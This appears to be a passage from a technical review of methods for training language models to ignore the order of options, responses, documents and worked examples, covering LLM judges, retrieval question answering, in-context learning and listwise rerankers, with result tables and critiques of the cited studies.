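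| Test set | Pairs | Accuracy, without → with swapping | Same verdict in both orders, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 76.4% → 81.4% | 88.5% → 91.9% |
| HHH-Alignment | 221 | 88.5% → 88.7% | 93.2% → 90.0% |
| MT-Bench | 2,354 | 78.7% → 80.5% | 88.3% → 88.4% |

They conclude that swapping did not significantly improve consistency but raised accuracy on every set. On HHH-Alignment, however, accuracy rose by only one verdict and consistency fell by only seven pairs, so the results on the other two sets are more informative.

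On LLMBar, which tests whether a judge notices that an attractive response has ignored the instruction, swapping reduced changed verdicts by 3.4 points and raised accuracy by 5.0 points. The drop in changed verdicts can explain at most 1.7 points of that gain, because a pair whose verdict changes with the order already counts as half right. The share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders must therefore have fallen too, from about 18% to 15%. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose while consistency barely changed.

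Swapping therefore seems to have helped this judge mostly in ways that had little to do with order. It may have helped because the swapped copies double the number of training examples, or because swapping, like shuffling options, discourages memorisation.

Two differences could explain why JudgeLM's consistency improved more. The 7B JudgeLM started at 73%, while the Llama judge was already at 88% or more without swapping, so it had less room to improve. The Llama judge also had about 80 times as many training examples. If the better response comes first about half the time, a judge can learn from a large dataset to ignore order even without swapped copies. JudgeLM's 7B results fit this explanation, because swapping alone added 5.4 points with 3,500 examples, while all the techniques together added only 1.0 point with 100,000. The 33B judge's gain of 3.4 points with 100,000 examples fits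 it less well.

The two studies also used different base models and sources of verdicts, so they can't settle the question. An experiment could settle it by training one model on increasing amounts of data, with and without swapping, and keeping the number of training steps the same.

The difficult pairs improved consistency more than swapping did. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same verdict in both orders on 64.9% of test pairs before training, 79.5% after training on the human preferences, and 89.0% when Park and colleagues added the difficult pairs. Both trained judges used swapping, so the last 9.5 points came from learning to spot errors in attractive responses.

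### Training on misleading responses

Zhou and colleagues extended this approach to 12 types of bias, including position, length, a confident tone, citations and the apparent opinion of the majority. For biases in a response's style, they kept the better response and had GPT-4o write an additional, worse one that contained subtle errors and emphasised the chosen feature. GPT-4o then checked that the original response was still better, and they discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed. For position bias, they placed the worse response first.

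They trained two kinds of judge. The first writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained it on a small number of GPT-4o's explanations and then with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for a badly formatted reply. No part of the reward depended on whether the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

The second kind gives each response a score without seeing the other one. Its loss compares the better response's score s⁺ with the scores of the original worse response, s⁻, and of the misleading ones, s̃ᵢ:

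$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}+\sum_i e^{\tilde s_i/\tau}}$$

The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. If the better response scores 2 and the ordinary worse one scores 1, the loss is 0.13. Adding a misleading response with a score of 1.5 raises the loss to 0.41, which training can reduce by lowering that response's score.

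The table shows results for judges built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second column gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when one of the biases was added. The remaining columns give results on ordinary judging tests, where a judge that writes verdicts must be right in both orders.

| Judge | Overturned by bias | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
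| Untrained | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% | 59.3% | 45.8% |
| Written verdicts, ordinary data | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Written verdicts, misleading examples added | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Scores, ordinary data | 30.4% | 87.4% | 62.3% | 72.6% | 67.5% |
| Scores, misleading examples added | 12.2% | 90.6% | 58.3% | 71.6% | 71.3% |

Training on the misleading examples roughly halved the written-verdict judge's sensitivity to bias but lowered its scores on the ordinary tests by 0.7 to 3.7 points. The scoring judge improved on two of those tests and got worse on the other two. Doubling the share of misleading examples in the written-verdict judge's training data made that judge less accurate on three of the four ordinary tests.

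The published averages combine all the biases, so they don't show whether the judge became less sensitive to order. The ordinary tests give no sign of an improvement over plain reinforcement learning. The share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders fell on all four tests. That share would have risen if the judge had stopped changing its verdicts with the order and settled on the right response in some of those pairs.

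The judges may also have overcorrected. Training raised the Qwen judge's accuracy from 61.4% to 77.4% on the biased pairs, but only from 71.8% to 72.1% on the original pairs. A judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. Its higher accuracy on the biased pairs suggests that it had learned to treat features such as a confident tone as signs of a bad response, perhaps because GPT-4o had added them only to worse responses. Park and colleagues warn that their own difficult pairs naturally introduce an opposite bias.

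A judge trained on too many pairs with the worse response first could likewise learn to favour the second response. Adding a copy of each pair with the order swapped avoids this, because the better response then appears equally often in each position.

### Reinforcement learning with both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch, so that their J1 judges could be rewarded for being right in both. They trained the judges on 22,000 artificial pairs. For 17,000 chat requests, a model wrote the worse response by answering an altered version of the request. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer.

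On JudgeBench, Llama-3.1-8B was right in both orders on 32.3% of pairs before this training, while the 8B version of J1 was right on 42.0%. EvalPlanner, an earlier Llama judge of the same size, reached 30.2% after training on the same pairs with DPO. At 70B, the model scored 48.6% before judge training, EvalPlanner 56.6% and J1 60.0%. J1 also beat EvalPlanner on a large benchmark that uses only one order (59.8% against 54.1% at 8B), so part of its lead on JudgeBench probably comes from better judgement in general.

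Choosing the order at random during training is simpler and needs no agreement reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses random order to train a judge called Rubric-ARM, which stayed stable when the responses changed places. Two other trained judges were sensitive to order. On one test of instruction following, RRM-7B scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, for an average of 52.7%, barely better than guessing. RM-R1-7B scored 81.8% and 69.9% on a similar test. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random order, because the judges also differ in data and methods.

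Reinforcement learning alone may not make judges consistent on hard pairs. Xu and colleagues found that judges, including those trained with reinforcement learning, became less consistent as the task got harder, which led them to develop EIS-GRPO. *ConsistRM* hypothesizes that on hard examples a model learns shallow links between prompts and answers instead of sound reasoning.

### Scoring one response at a time

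A judge that sees only one response at a time can't be influenced by the order of two. But most training data records only which response is better, not how good each one is. Whitehouse and colleagues train a judge to score single responses without needing scores in the data, by splitting each pair into two prompts. The judge reasons about each response separately and scores it from 0 to 10, and it earns a reward of 1 if the better response gets the higher score.

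One disadvantage of scoring responses separately is that the scores often tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had untrained judges score responses from 1 to 9. On RewardBench, the most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. With a finer scale of 1 to 99, 20% and 24% still tied.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, breaks most of these ties. For example, a judge might give one response a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and the other a 7 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. The most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.9. In the pairs that had tied, the response with the higher average was usually the better one, and Llama's overall accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

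Separate scoring also prevents the judge from comparing details directly, and how much this matters seems to depend on the judge. At their best settings, GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of RewardBench pairs when it compared the responses and 88.0% when it scored them separately, while Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% against 76.8%. Wang and colleagues had averaged the comparisons over both orders, so position bias can't fully explain Llama's result. They suggest that comparing two responses requires a stronger model.

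The results for the trained Qwen judges in the table above also favor scoring. With the misleading examples, the scoring judge's accuracy was 9 to 12 percentage points higher than the share of pairs the written-verdict judge got right in both orders. The two judges were trained differently, so this doesn't prove that scoring is better, but a developer who has a small model and needs only a ranking should probably try scoring first. The scoring judge doesn't give written reasons, so it is unsuitable for uses that require them.

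### Ties can make a judge look consistent

A judge that calls every pair a tie gives the same verdict in both orders every time. Consistency can therefore rise because a judge has stopped choosing. Zarei and colleagues measured this by comparing a forced choice with a prompt that also allowed "Equal". These are the results for GPT-5-mini when it judged summaries on four separate criteria, after first writing an analysis, with the article at the end of the prompt:

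| Result over the two orders | Forced choice | "Equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Same summary won twice | 65.5% | 13.2% |
| "Equal" twice | – | 59.0% |
| "Equal" in one order only | – | 20.0% |
| Same place won twice | 34.5% | 7.8% |

When the judge was allowed to answer "Equal", consistency rose from 65.5% to 72.2%, but only because answering "Equal" in both orders counts as consistent. The judge named a winner in both orders on only 21% of pairs, and in 37% of those it chose a different winner when the order was swapped, slightly more than the 34.5% under forced choice. The study has no human verdicts, so it is unknown whether the ties were correct.

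With a simpler prompt that asked only which summary was better overall, allowing the answer "Equal" made consistency worse in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. The judges reversed their choice less often but frequently picked a winner in one order and a tie in the other.

Ties can also distort training. If a PA-GRPO judge could declare a tie, doing so in both orders would earn −1 for accuracy and +1 for agreement, a total of zero. Always picking the first response earns −1 on average, so the judge could improve its reward by declaring ties instead. Rewarding the judge only when it is right in both orders avoids this problem, because a tie earns nothing, while even random guessing earns the reward a quarter of the time.

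Zhang and colleagues prove that when ties are forbidden, we can't tell from people's choices how often they see no real difference. If 60% of the recorded choices favour X, everyone may have had a preference, or 30% may have preferred X and 20% Y, with the undecided half left out of the data. A judge trained on such choices may learn to name the same winner in both orders even when people would call the responses equal.

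## Training for documents and examples that can appear in any order

A judge model that compares two responses can see them in only two orders, but a chatbot that answers from search results may have 20 documents in its prompt, which can appear in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Averaging over all of them is impossible. Even a few extra orders take a lot of computation, because 20 documents take up about 3,300 tokens. Worked examples, which users put in a prompt to show a model what kind of answer they want, raise the same problem.

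In these tasks, the model usually answers in its own words rather than choosing a lettered option, so the main concern is position bias. Often only one document contains the answer, and researchers measure the bias by moving this key document through the list. Models tend to do best when it comes first or last, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Vicuna-7B 20 documents per question. The model answered 62.8% of questions correctly when the key document came first, 51.3% when it came fifteenth and 63.5% when it came last.

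Ma and colleagues judge a method by its average accuracy across positions and its accuracy at the worst position. A method that evens out accuracy only by lowering it at the start and end of the input improves neither measure.

### Learning from the best position

*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's answers from its best position as training targets for the other positions. The method, Pos2Distill, resembles distillation from order-averaged answers, but the target comes from a single favourable order, so the teacher doesn't have to answer each question many times.

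They noticed that when moving the key document makes an answer wrong, the error usually starts at one or a few tokens. In one case the model wrote "M" where the right answer had "W", and when they corrected that token by hand, it completed the answer correctly. They therefore wanted a loss that corrects individual tokens.

Pos2Distill first puts the key document at the top of the list and has the model answer. It then builds about four to six new prompts with the key document in other places. At each token of the first answer, it compares the probabilities of the original model, with the key document first, with those of the model in training, with the key document at position i:

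$$L_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid \text{key document first})\,\big\|\,P_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid \text{key document at } i)\big)$$

The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, so the targets can't get worse during training.

Some positions are harder to correct than others, and Pos2Distill gives them more weight. The weight of a training example with loss L at position i is

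$$w = \frac{\exp(\bar L_i)}{\sum_k \exp(\bar L_k)} \times \frac{L}{\max L \text{ at position } i}$$

where the bar denotes the average loss at a position within the current batch. If three positions have average losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the first factor is 0.22, 0.30 and 0.49, so the hardest position counts more than twice as much as the easiest. The second factor favours the hardest examples at each position.

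This training can damage the best position, because the model learns that the answer may be anywhere and pays less attention to the top of the list. Wang and colleagues therefore add an anchoring loss that preserves the model's performance when the key document comes first:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{weighted}} + \lambda L_{\text{anchor}}$$

They set λ to 1 when they tested each part on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google, with the key document at five of the 20 positions.

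| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Teacher's written answers only | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 |
| KL loss | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| KL loss and weighting | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| KL loss, weighting and anchoring | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

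Without anchoring or weighting, the KL loss lowered the model's score at the first position by nearly 12 points. The full method reduced that drop to 3.7 points. Training on the teacher's written answers did much worse than the KL loss, perhaps because a written answer contains the tokens the teacher produced but not the probabilities of the alternatives.

Mistral-7B lost less accuracy at the first position, falling from 72.5% to 70.5%. Wang and colleagues report that its average rose from 64.8% to 71.1%, although the five published scores after training average 71.5%. Accuracy at the other four positions rose by almost 9 points on average. If those four are equally likely, training raises overall accuracy unless the search engine puts the key document first more than about 82% of the time.

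Plain fine-tuning on the same benchmark helped much less. It brought Qwen1.5-7B to an average of 62.2%, compared with 68.4% for Pos2Distill, and Llama-3-8B to 63.9%, compared with 67.0%. Mistral-7B averaged 65.7% with plain fine-tuning but reached 70.2% with Pos2Distill using only 250 training examples. Wang and colleagues think models learn faster with Pos2Distill because its targets are close to what they already write.

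The improvement also held for longer lists. Training Mistral-7B on lists of 20 documents raised its average accuracy on lists of 50 from 63.1% to 67.2% and reduced the gap between its best and worst positions from 17.8 points to 3.0.

### Questions that need two documents

When a question requires a model to combine facts from several documents, its answer depends on where each document is, how far apart the documents are and which comes first. The model's errors also involve whole lines of reasoning, so correcting single tokens may not be enough.

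For these questions, Wang and colleagues use a second version of Pos2Distill. They put the two key documents at the end of the list, in the order the reasoning needs them, because models tend to do best with this arrangement. The model writes out its reasoning and answer. They then use ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train it to produce the same text for several arrangements with the key documents elsewhere.

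Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on two-document questions from MusiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, ranged from 26.8% to 38.4% depending on where the documents were. After training, it ranged from 46.5% to 51.3%.

Much of this improvement comes from training on written reasoning in general. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 28.7% of all MusiQue questions correctly when it reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose to 43.3% with LongFaith, which fine-tunes on reasoning without repeating it across arrangements, and to 46.2% with Pos2Distill, which does repeat it. Accuracy differed between arrangements by 9.3 points after LongFaith and 4.8 after Pos2Distill, so repeating the reasoning seems to have improved consistency more than accuracy.

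Each version also helped on the other's task, though less than on its own. In a test with a Qwen model, the version for single documents raised accuracy by 3.3 points on MusiQue and 2.5 on HotpotQA, both sets of multi-step questions, while the reasoning version raised it by 7.1 and 5.6 points. On NaturalQuestions and WebQuestions, whose questions need only one document, the reasoning version raised accuracy by 1.6 and 2.8 points.

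### Shuffling the other documents too

Pos2Distill did much worse when Ma and colleagues reimplemented it with LoRA on Vicuna-7B. They compared it with fine-tuning on correct answers and with their own method, ExSD. These are the results in percent for 452 questions with 20 documents:

| Training | First | Middle | Last | Average | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
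| Pos2Distill | 60.4 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 52.7 |
| Correct answers, search order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 63.4 | 53.3 |
| Correct answers, shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| ExSD | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 58.4 |

The comparison may be unfair to Pos2Distill, because Ma and colleagues used one new position per question, while Wang and colleagues recommend four to six. Pos2Distill also depends on how accurate the model is when the key document is in the best position. Vicuna answered only 62.8% of questions correctly with the key document first, so even if it had learned to give those same answers at every position, it would still have scored below the models trained on correct answers.

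The two rows with correct answers differ in how the wrong documents were arranged. Search engines put the most convincing documents first, so in search order the early wrong documents look more like the answer than the late ones. Ma and colleagues prove that an ideal model trained on such lists learns to discount early documents, even if the right document is equally likely to be in any position.

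Suppose that the right document looks convincing 80% of the time in any position, while a wrong one looks convincing 40% of the time in first place and 10% in last place. The right document is then twice as likely as a wrong one to look convincing in first place, and eight times as likely in last place, so the model should trust a convincing document more when it comes last. If the wrong documents are also shuffled, this difference disappears and the ideal model ignores position. In the table, shuffling them raised accuracy at the first position from 53.3% to 62.2%.

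ExSD (exchangeable self-distillation) shuffles the documents and trains the model to match the answer it gives when it reads only the key document. This requires knowing which document is the key one, but not the correct answer. On a separate set of 735 questions, ExSD raised Vicuna's average accuracy from 52.0% to 60.7% and its worst-position accuracy from 46.7% to 55.1%. Both measures improved in all six models that Ma and colleagues tested, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

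Fine-tuning on correct answers with shuffled documents did about as well on average and better at the worst position. It is probably the simplest choice for a developer who has them, but Ma and colleagues report that ExSD changes the model's behaviour on other tasks far less.

### Training on the worst order of examples

A set of worked examples usually has no single key item to put in the best place, so it isn't clear which order should be the teacher. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the order in which the model does worst and trains the model on that.

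Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over the orders in the training data, but a model with a low average can still do badly in one order. Suppose one model has losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0 in three orders, and another has 1.1 in each. The first has the lower average loss (1.0 against 1.1), but the second has the lower worst-case loss (1.1 against 2.0). PEARL is designed to produce the second kind of model.

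Trying every order to find the worst would take too long, so PEARL trains a second, smaller network to propose difficult ones. The two networks have opposite goals:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\big(L(\theta,\phi) - \beta H(\phi)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the language model's weights and φ for the second network's. L is the language model's loss on the proposed orders. The second network takes several training steps to raise this loss, then the language model takes one to lower it, and the cycle repeats. The term βH, explained below, keeps the second network from raising the loss through unintended shortcuts.

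The second network reads the examples and produces a square table of scores, which estimate how much harder the task would become if each pair of examples swapped places. To turn the table into an order, PEARL needs to match examples to places one to one. The Sinkhorn step moves towards this by making all the scores positive, then repeatedly dividing each row by its sum and each column by its sum.

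With two examples, suppose the positive scores are 4 and 1 in the first row and 1 and 1 in the second. Dividing by the row sums gives 0.8 and 0.2, then 0.5 and 0.5. The columns now add up to 1.3 and 0.7, so the next division corrects them but slightly upsets the rows. After enough repetitions, the table settles at

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row and column now adds up to 1, so the entries can serve as probabilities. Each example keeps its place with probability 2/3. To draw one order, PEARL adds random noise to the scores and divides them by a small number before the Sinkhorn step. The division pushes the resulting entries close to 0 or 1. All these operations are smooth, so ordinary gradient training can adjust the second network.

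PEARL applies the table to the examples' internal representations. Entries near one half would blend the examples together, making the task harder by garbling the text. Subtracting H, the entropy of the entries, discourages such values.

After training, Chen and colleagues discard the second network, so the language model needs no extra computation when it answers.

Llama-3-8B was trained on 1,950 examples from 13 tasks and tested on 400 questions from four other tasks. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with a reference answer. The worst-case score uses the lowest-scoring order for each question.

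| Worked examples | Plain fine-tuning: average / worst | Shuffled examples: average / worst | PEARL: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 48.6 | 62.9 / 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 63.1 / 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 / 30.6 | 57.7 / 31.8 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

Random shuffling barely changed worst-case performance and lowered average performance with three or four examples, while PEARL improved both. Chen and colleagues suggest that a capable model learns the random orders quickly, so it learns more from difficult ones.

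PEARL still left a lot of order dependence. With four examples, its worst case was 23.5 points below its average, compared with 29.1 points after plain fine-tuning. With two examples, the difference was 6.5 points compared with 7.9, so most of the worst-case gain came from doing better in general. (On two of the four tasks, PEARL's averages with three and four examples are identical to the decimal, which may be a copying error.)

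PEARL came closer to removing the dependence on order in a simpler experiment. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to infer a linear function from input-output examples, a task in which the order of the examples is irrelevant. With three examples, PEARL reduced the average error from 1.45 under standard training to 0.86, and the worst-case error from 2.67 to 0.92. With five examples, PEARL's average error was 0.87, but its worst-case error was still 1.33.

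Llama-3-8B was trained on prompts with at most five examples, but PEARL also improved its average score on prompts with many more. The PEARL model scored 70.5 with 16 examples, while the plain fine-tuned model scored 68.1 with 64 examples.

### Rankers that receive a sorted list

Search systems often work in two stages. A fast first stage picks perhaps 100 passages and sorts them roughly by relevance, then a slower reranker reads them and improves the order. The first stage's order contains information about relevance, so a reranker that ignores it might do worse.

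Pradeep, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2023) tested this directly in *RankVicuna*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce GPT-3.5's rankings of 20 passages for each of 100,000 queries. They trained one version on the passages in their original order only, and the other on shuffled copies as well. The table gives nDCG@10, a measure of the quality of the top ten results from 0 to 1, averaged over two test sets. BM25 is a first-stage retriever that matches keywords, and SPLADE++ is a stronger one that uses a neural network.

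| Incoming list | First stage alone | Trained without shuffling | Trained with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, sorted | 0.493 | 0.652 | 0.662 |
| BM25, shuffled | – | 0.559 | 0.662 |
| SPLADE++, sorted | 0.725 | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| SPLADE++, shuffled | – | 0.563 | 0.717 |

Training with shuffled copies lowered the score by 0.013 on the well-sorted SPLADE++ lists, more than a third of the reranker's gain over the first stage. It did not lower the score on the BM25 lists, and it raised the score by 0.10 to 0.15 when the input lists were shuffled. Pradeep and colleagues call this a trade-off between effectiveness and robustness, but the small loss could be chance, because the two test sets have only 97 queries in total.

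Their next model, described in *RankZephyr* (2023), was also trained on shuffled copies, but it started from a better base model and learned from GPT-4's rankings too. It scored 0.799 on sorted SPLADE++ lists and 0.779 on shuffled ones, while GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.731 to 0.575. The better base model and teacher therefore made up for any accuracy lost to shuffling.

Some of the remaining drop may come from how these rerankers move through the list rather than from position bias. They read 20 passages at a time and move up ten places at each step, so only about ten passages from each group can move up to the next. If shuffling puts many relevant passages near the bottom, some may stay there even if the ranker treats every position alike.

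Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, found no overall cost from shuffling. They compared random shuffling with a balanced version, which shuffles each list, divides it into groups and rotates the groups so that every passage appears in different parts of the list. Their full method, DebiasFirst, also changes the loss. It measures how often a ranker moves a passage from each input position to each output position, and gives the rarer moves more weight. These are the average nDCG@10 scores on ten test sets:

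| Training of a 7-billion-parameter ranker | Sorted lists | Shuffled lists |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 0.502 | 0.403 |
| Random shuffling | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| Balanced shuffling | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| DebiasFirst | 0.524 | 0.520 |

The first stage scored only 0.431 on these sets, so its order was less informative than SPLADE++'s in the earlier experiment. This may explain why shuffling improved the results even on sorted lists. Random shuffling still did slightly worse than no shuffling on three of the ten sets. Qiao and colleagues also tested a relevant passage at each of the 20 positions, and DebiasFirst did worse than RankZephyr when that passage was in the first three. Like Pos2Distill, it did slightly worse in the positions that had been easiest.

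A reranker trained on shuffled passages can still depend on how the passages are numbered. Rerankers usually refer to passages by number, and RankZephyr's training prompts always numbered them in order from the top. In *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025), shuffling the numbers lowered RankZephyr's average score by 3.7 points out of 100, and reversing them lowered it by 5.3. Training would probably have to shuffle the numbers as well to prevent this.

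Recent rankers vary widely in how much the order of their input affects them. *ResRank* (2026) describes one that still ranks best when its candidates arrive in BM25 order. In *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026), shuffling a ranker's 50 candidates lowered recall in its top three results by at most 3.4 points.

Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, tested models that pick from a list of options without writing any text. On SciFact, a search test built from scientific claims, with up to 100 passages as options, shuffling had these effects:

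| Model | Sorted | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Gemini Decision 1 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 0.525 | 0.180 |

v1.2 produced useful rankings from shuffled lists, but they still scored below the 0.679 that BM25 keyword search achieved alone. Gemini Decision 1's results hardly depended on the input order, and it was still among the best on sorted lists. A ranker that judges relevance well enough can therefore ignore the input order without a visible loss, but these models differ in too many ways to show how much any one of them would lose from shuffled training.

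Gruber argues that relying on the order does no harm when the first-stage search ranks candidates well. It becomes a risk when a system merges candidates from several searches without ranking them together, because their order is then only weakly related to relevance. A developer who always has a strong first stage may prefer to keep sorted lists in the training data, as Pradeep and colleagues did alongside their shuffled copies.

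## Do the gains carry over to other tasks, formats and models?

Training that removes order dependence in one setting may not remove it in another. RankZephyr, for example, was trained on shuffled passages but still ranked worse when the passages' numbers were out of order. A developer therefore needs to know whether a trained model will ignore order on new datasets, in new layouts and in other languages, and whether the training harms its other abilities.

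### From one dataset to another

Guda and colleagues trained their consistency adapter on one of four datasets and tested it on the others. The Permutation Bias Metric fell for all eight combinations of model and training data in their summary, by 32% to 86% on average. Changes in accuracy ranged from −8.5% to +42%. They conclude that the adapter generally transfers well.

However, the summary doesn't measure transfer. For each pair of datasets, the appendix gives scores for an adapter trained on the test dataset and for one trained on the other dataset. The averages in the summary match the first set of scores. For the Llama adapter trained on QASC, the reported 8.5% loss of accuracy is the average of +3.1% on ARC-Challenge, −15.6% on TeleQnA and −13.1% on MedMCQA, but those scores come from adapters trained on the dataset they were tested on, not on QASC.

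The appendix's real transfer scores give different averages. The table leaves out Phi-2, because its scores conflict across the paper.

| Model and training data | Bias metric, summary | Bias metric, real transfer | Accuracy, summary | Accuracy, real transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MedMCQA | −50% | −4% | +2.8% | −0.7% |
| Qwen, TeleQnA | −51% | +9% | +2.9% | −2.2% |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | −41% | −29% | +2.6% | −23.5% |
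| Qwen, QASC | −32% | +31% | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| Llama, TeleQnA | −69% | −87% | +28.2% | −32.3% |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | −80% | −79% | +22.0% | −20.6% |
| Llama, QASC | −86% | −92% | −8.5% | −5.1% |

The bias metric fell in 19 of the 24 pairs of training and test data for these two models, but accuracy fell in 20. The Llama adapters had the largest drops in the metric, yet the fluctuation rate (the share of answers that change when the options are reversed) rose in 9 of Llama's 12 pairs.

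After Llama was trained on TeleQnA, its bias metric on QASC fell from 0.0046 to 0.0012, but its accuracy fell from 48.9% to 13.7%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Its fluctuation rate rose from 65% to 99.5%. With eight options, a model that always picks the same option number changes its answer every time the options are reversed, so Llama was probably picking the same number almost every time. A model that gave one number a probability of about 22% and the other seven about 11% each, whatever the options were, would have the same bias metric. Training had made the probabilities more even, but a small preference for one number still decided the answers.

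The adapters carried over especially poorly to longer lists of options. QASC has eight options, while the other datasets have at most five. Training on ARC-Challenge lowered Qwen's accuracy on QASC from 89.5% to 30.1%, possibly because an adapter trained on four options never learns how to treat the numbers 5 to 8. Training on MedMCQA lowered it only to 85.9%, and training on TeleQnA to 83.4%. Adapters trained on QASC changed accuracy on the shorter lists by between −3.0 and +1.4 points. But two of Llama's three results for the QASC adapter are nearly identical to those for the ARC-Challenge adapter, which may be a copying error.

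The summary is also inconsistent about letter preferences. According to the text, training Qwen on MedMCQA raised RStd by more than 200%, but the table shows a 41% fall. The table does list 207.74, but for CKLD, and that number comes from an appendix row whose scores are shifted by one column. In the actual transfer scores for this adapter, RStd rose by about 8% on average.

### Supervised and reinforcement methods on new judging tasks

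The PA-GRPO study by Zheng and colleagues is a better test of transfer because they trained on Chatbot Arena pairs and MMLU questions but took most of their benchmarks from other sources. They also reran PIF, the supervised method that trains on wrong pairings of letters and contents, and adapted it to pairs of responses.

PIF raised consistency over the untrained model in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark, but its gains for Llama were uneven. Llama's consistency rose from 25.2% to 84.6% on MT-Bench, whose conversational requests resemble those in Chatbot Arena, but reached only 37.1% on PreferenceBench. The training may have helped less on PreferenceBench because that benchmark gives the judge specific criteria for each request.

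| Consistency on PreferenceBench | Untrained | PIF | Plain GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.6% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.2% | 64.2% | 77.3% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 92.1% |

Training Qwen3-8B with PIF made it a less consistent judge and lowered its accuracy from 82.3% to 77.7%. Xue and colleagues designed PIF for multiple-choice questions, but it barely changed Llama's consistency on two of the three multiple-choice tests, which rose from 82.5% to 83.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 68.9% to 69.1% on TinyMMLU.

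These results may understate what PIF can do, because Xue and colleagues found that it worked well only after a preliminary round of training, and the description of the rerun doesn't include one. Still, the rerun suggests that PIF needs careful tuning for each new model and task.

Reinforcement learning carried over more reliably. PA-GRPO raised Llama's consistency on all seven benchmarks compared with the untrained model reasoning before it answered. The gains ranged from 3 points on GPQA to 26 on PreferenceBench. But plain GRPO produced most of the PreferenceBench gain too, so that part doesn't depend on the reward for agreement.

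### Moving only the letters or only the options

PA-GRPO trains on ordinary reordering, in which an option's letter and position change together. To find out whether the trained Llama had learned something more general, Zheng and colleagues also tested it with only the letters changed and with only the positions changed.

In the label-only test, the responses swap letters but keep their positions, so response X comes first in both prompts but is called A in one and B in the other. In the order-only test, the responses swap positions but keep their letters, so X is always A but comes first in one prompt and second in the other. The table shows how consistently the trained model chose the same response across the two prompts.

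| Benchmark | Both change, as in training | Letters only | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 88.0% | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| JudgeBench | 58.3% | 79.0% | 45.5% |
| PreferenceBench | 87.2% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| RewardBench | 82.7% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| GPQA | 57.2% | 67.2% | 65.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 92.9% | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| TinyMMLU | 81.9% | 83.8% | 80.5% |

A high score on just one of the separate tests doesn't show that a model ignores order. A judge that always picks the first response is perfectly consistent when only the letters change, as is one that always answers "A" when only the order changes. A judge that ignores both letters and positions would do well on both tests.

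The trained judge did fairly well on both tests on MT-Bench and RewardBench, so it had learned to handle more than one layout. On JudgeBench, it did much better with new letters than with a new order, which suggests it still had a position bias. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that the remaining sensitivity is often stronger for position than for labels.

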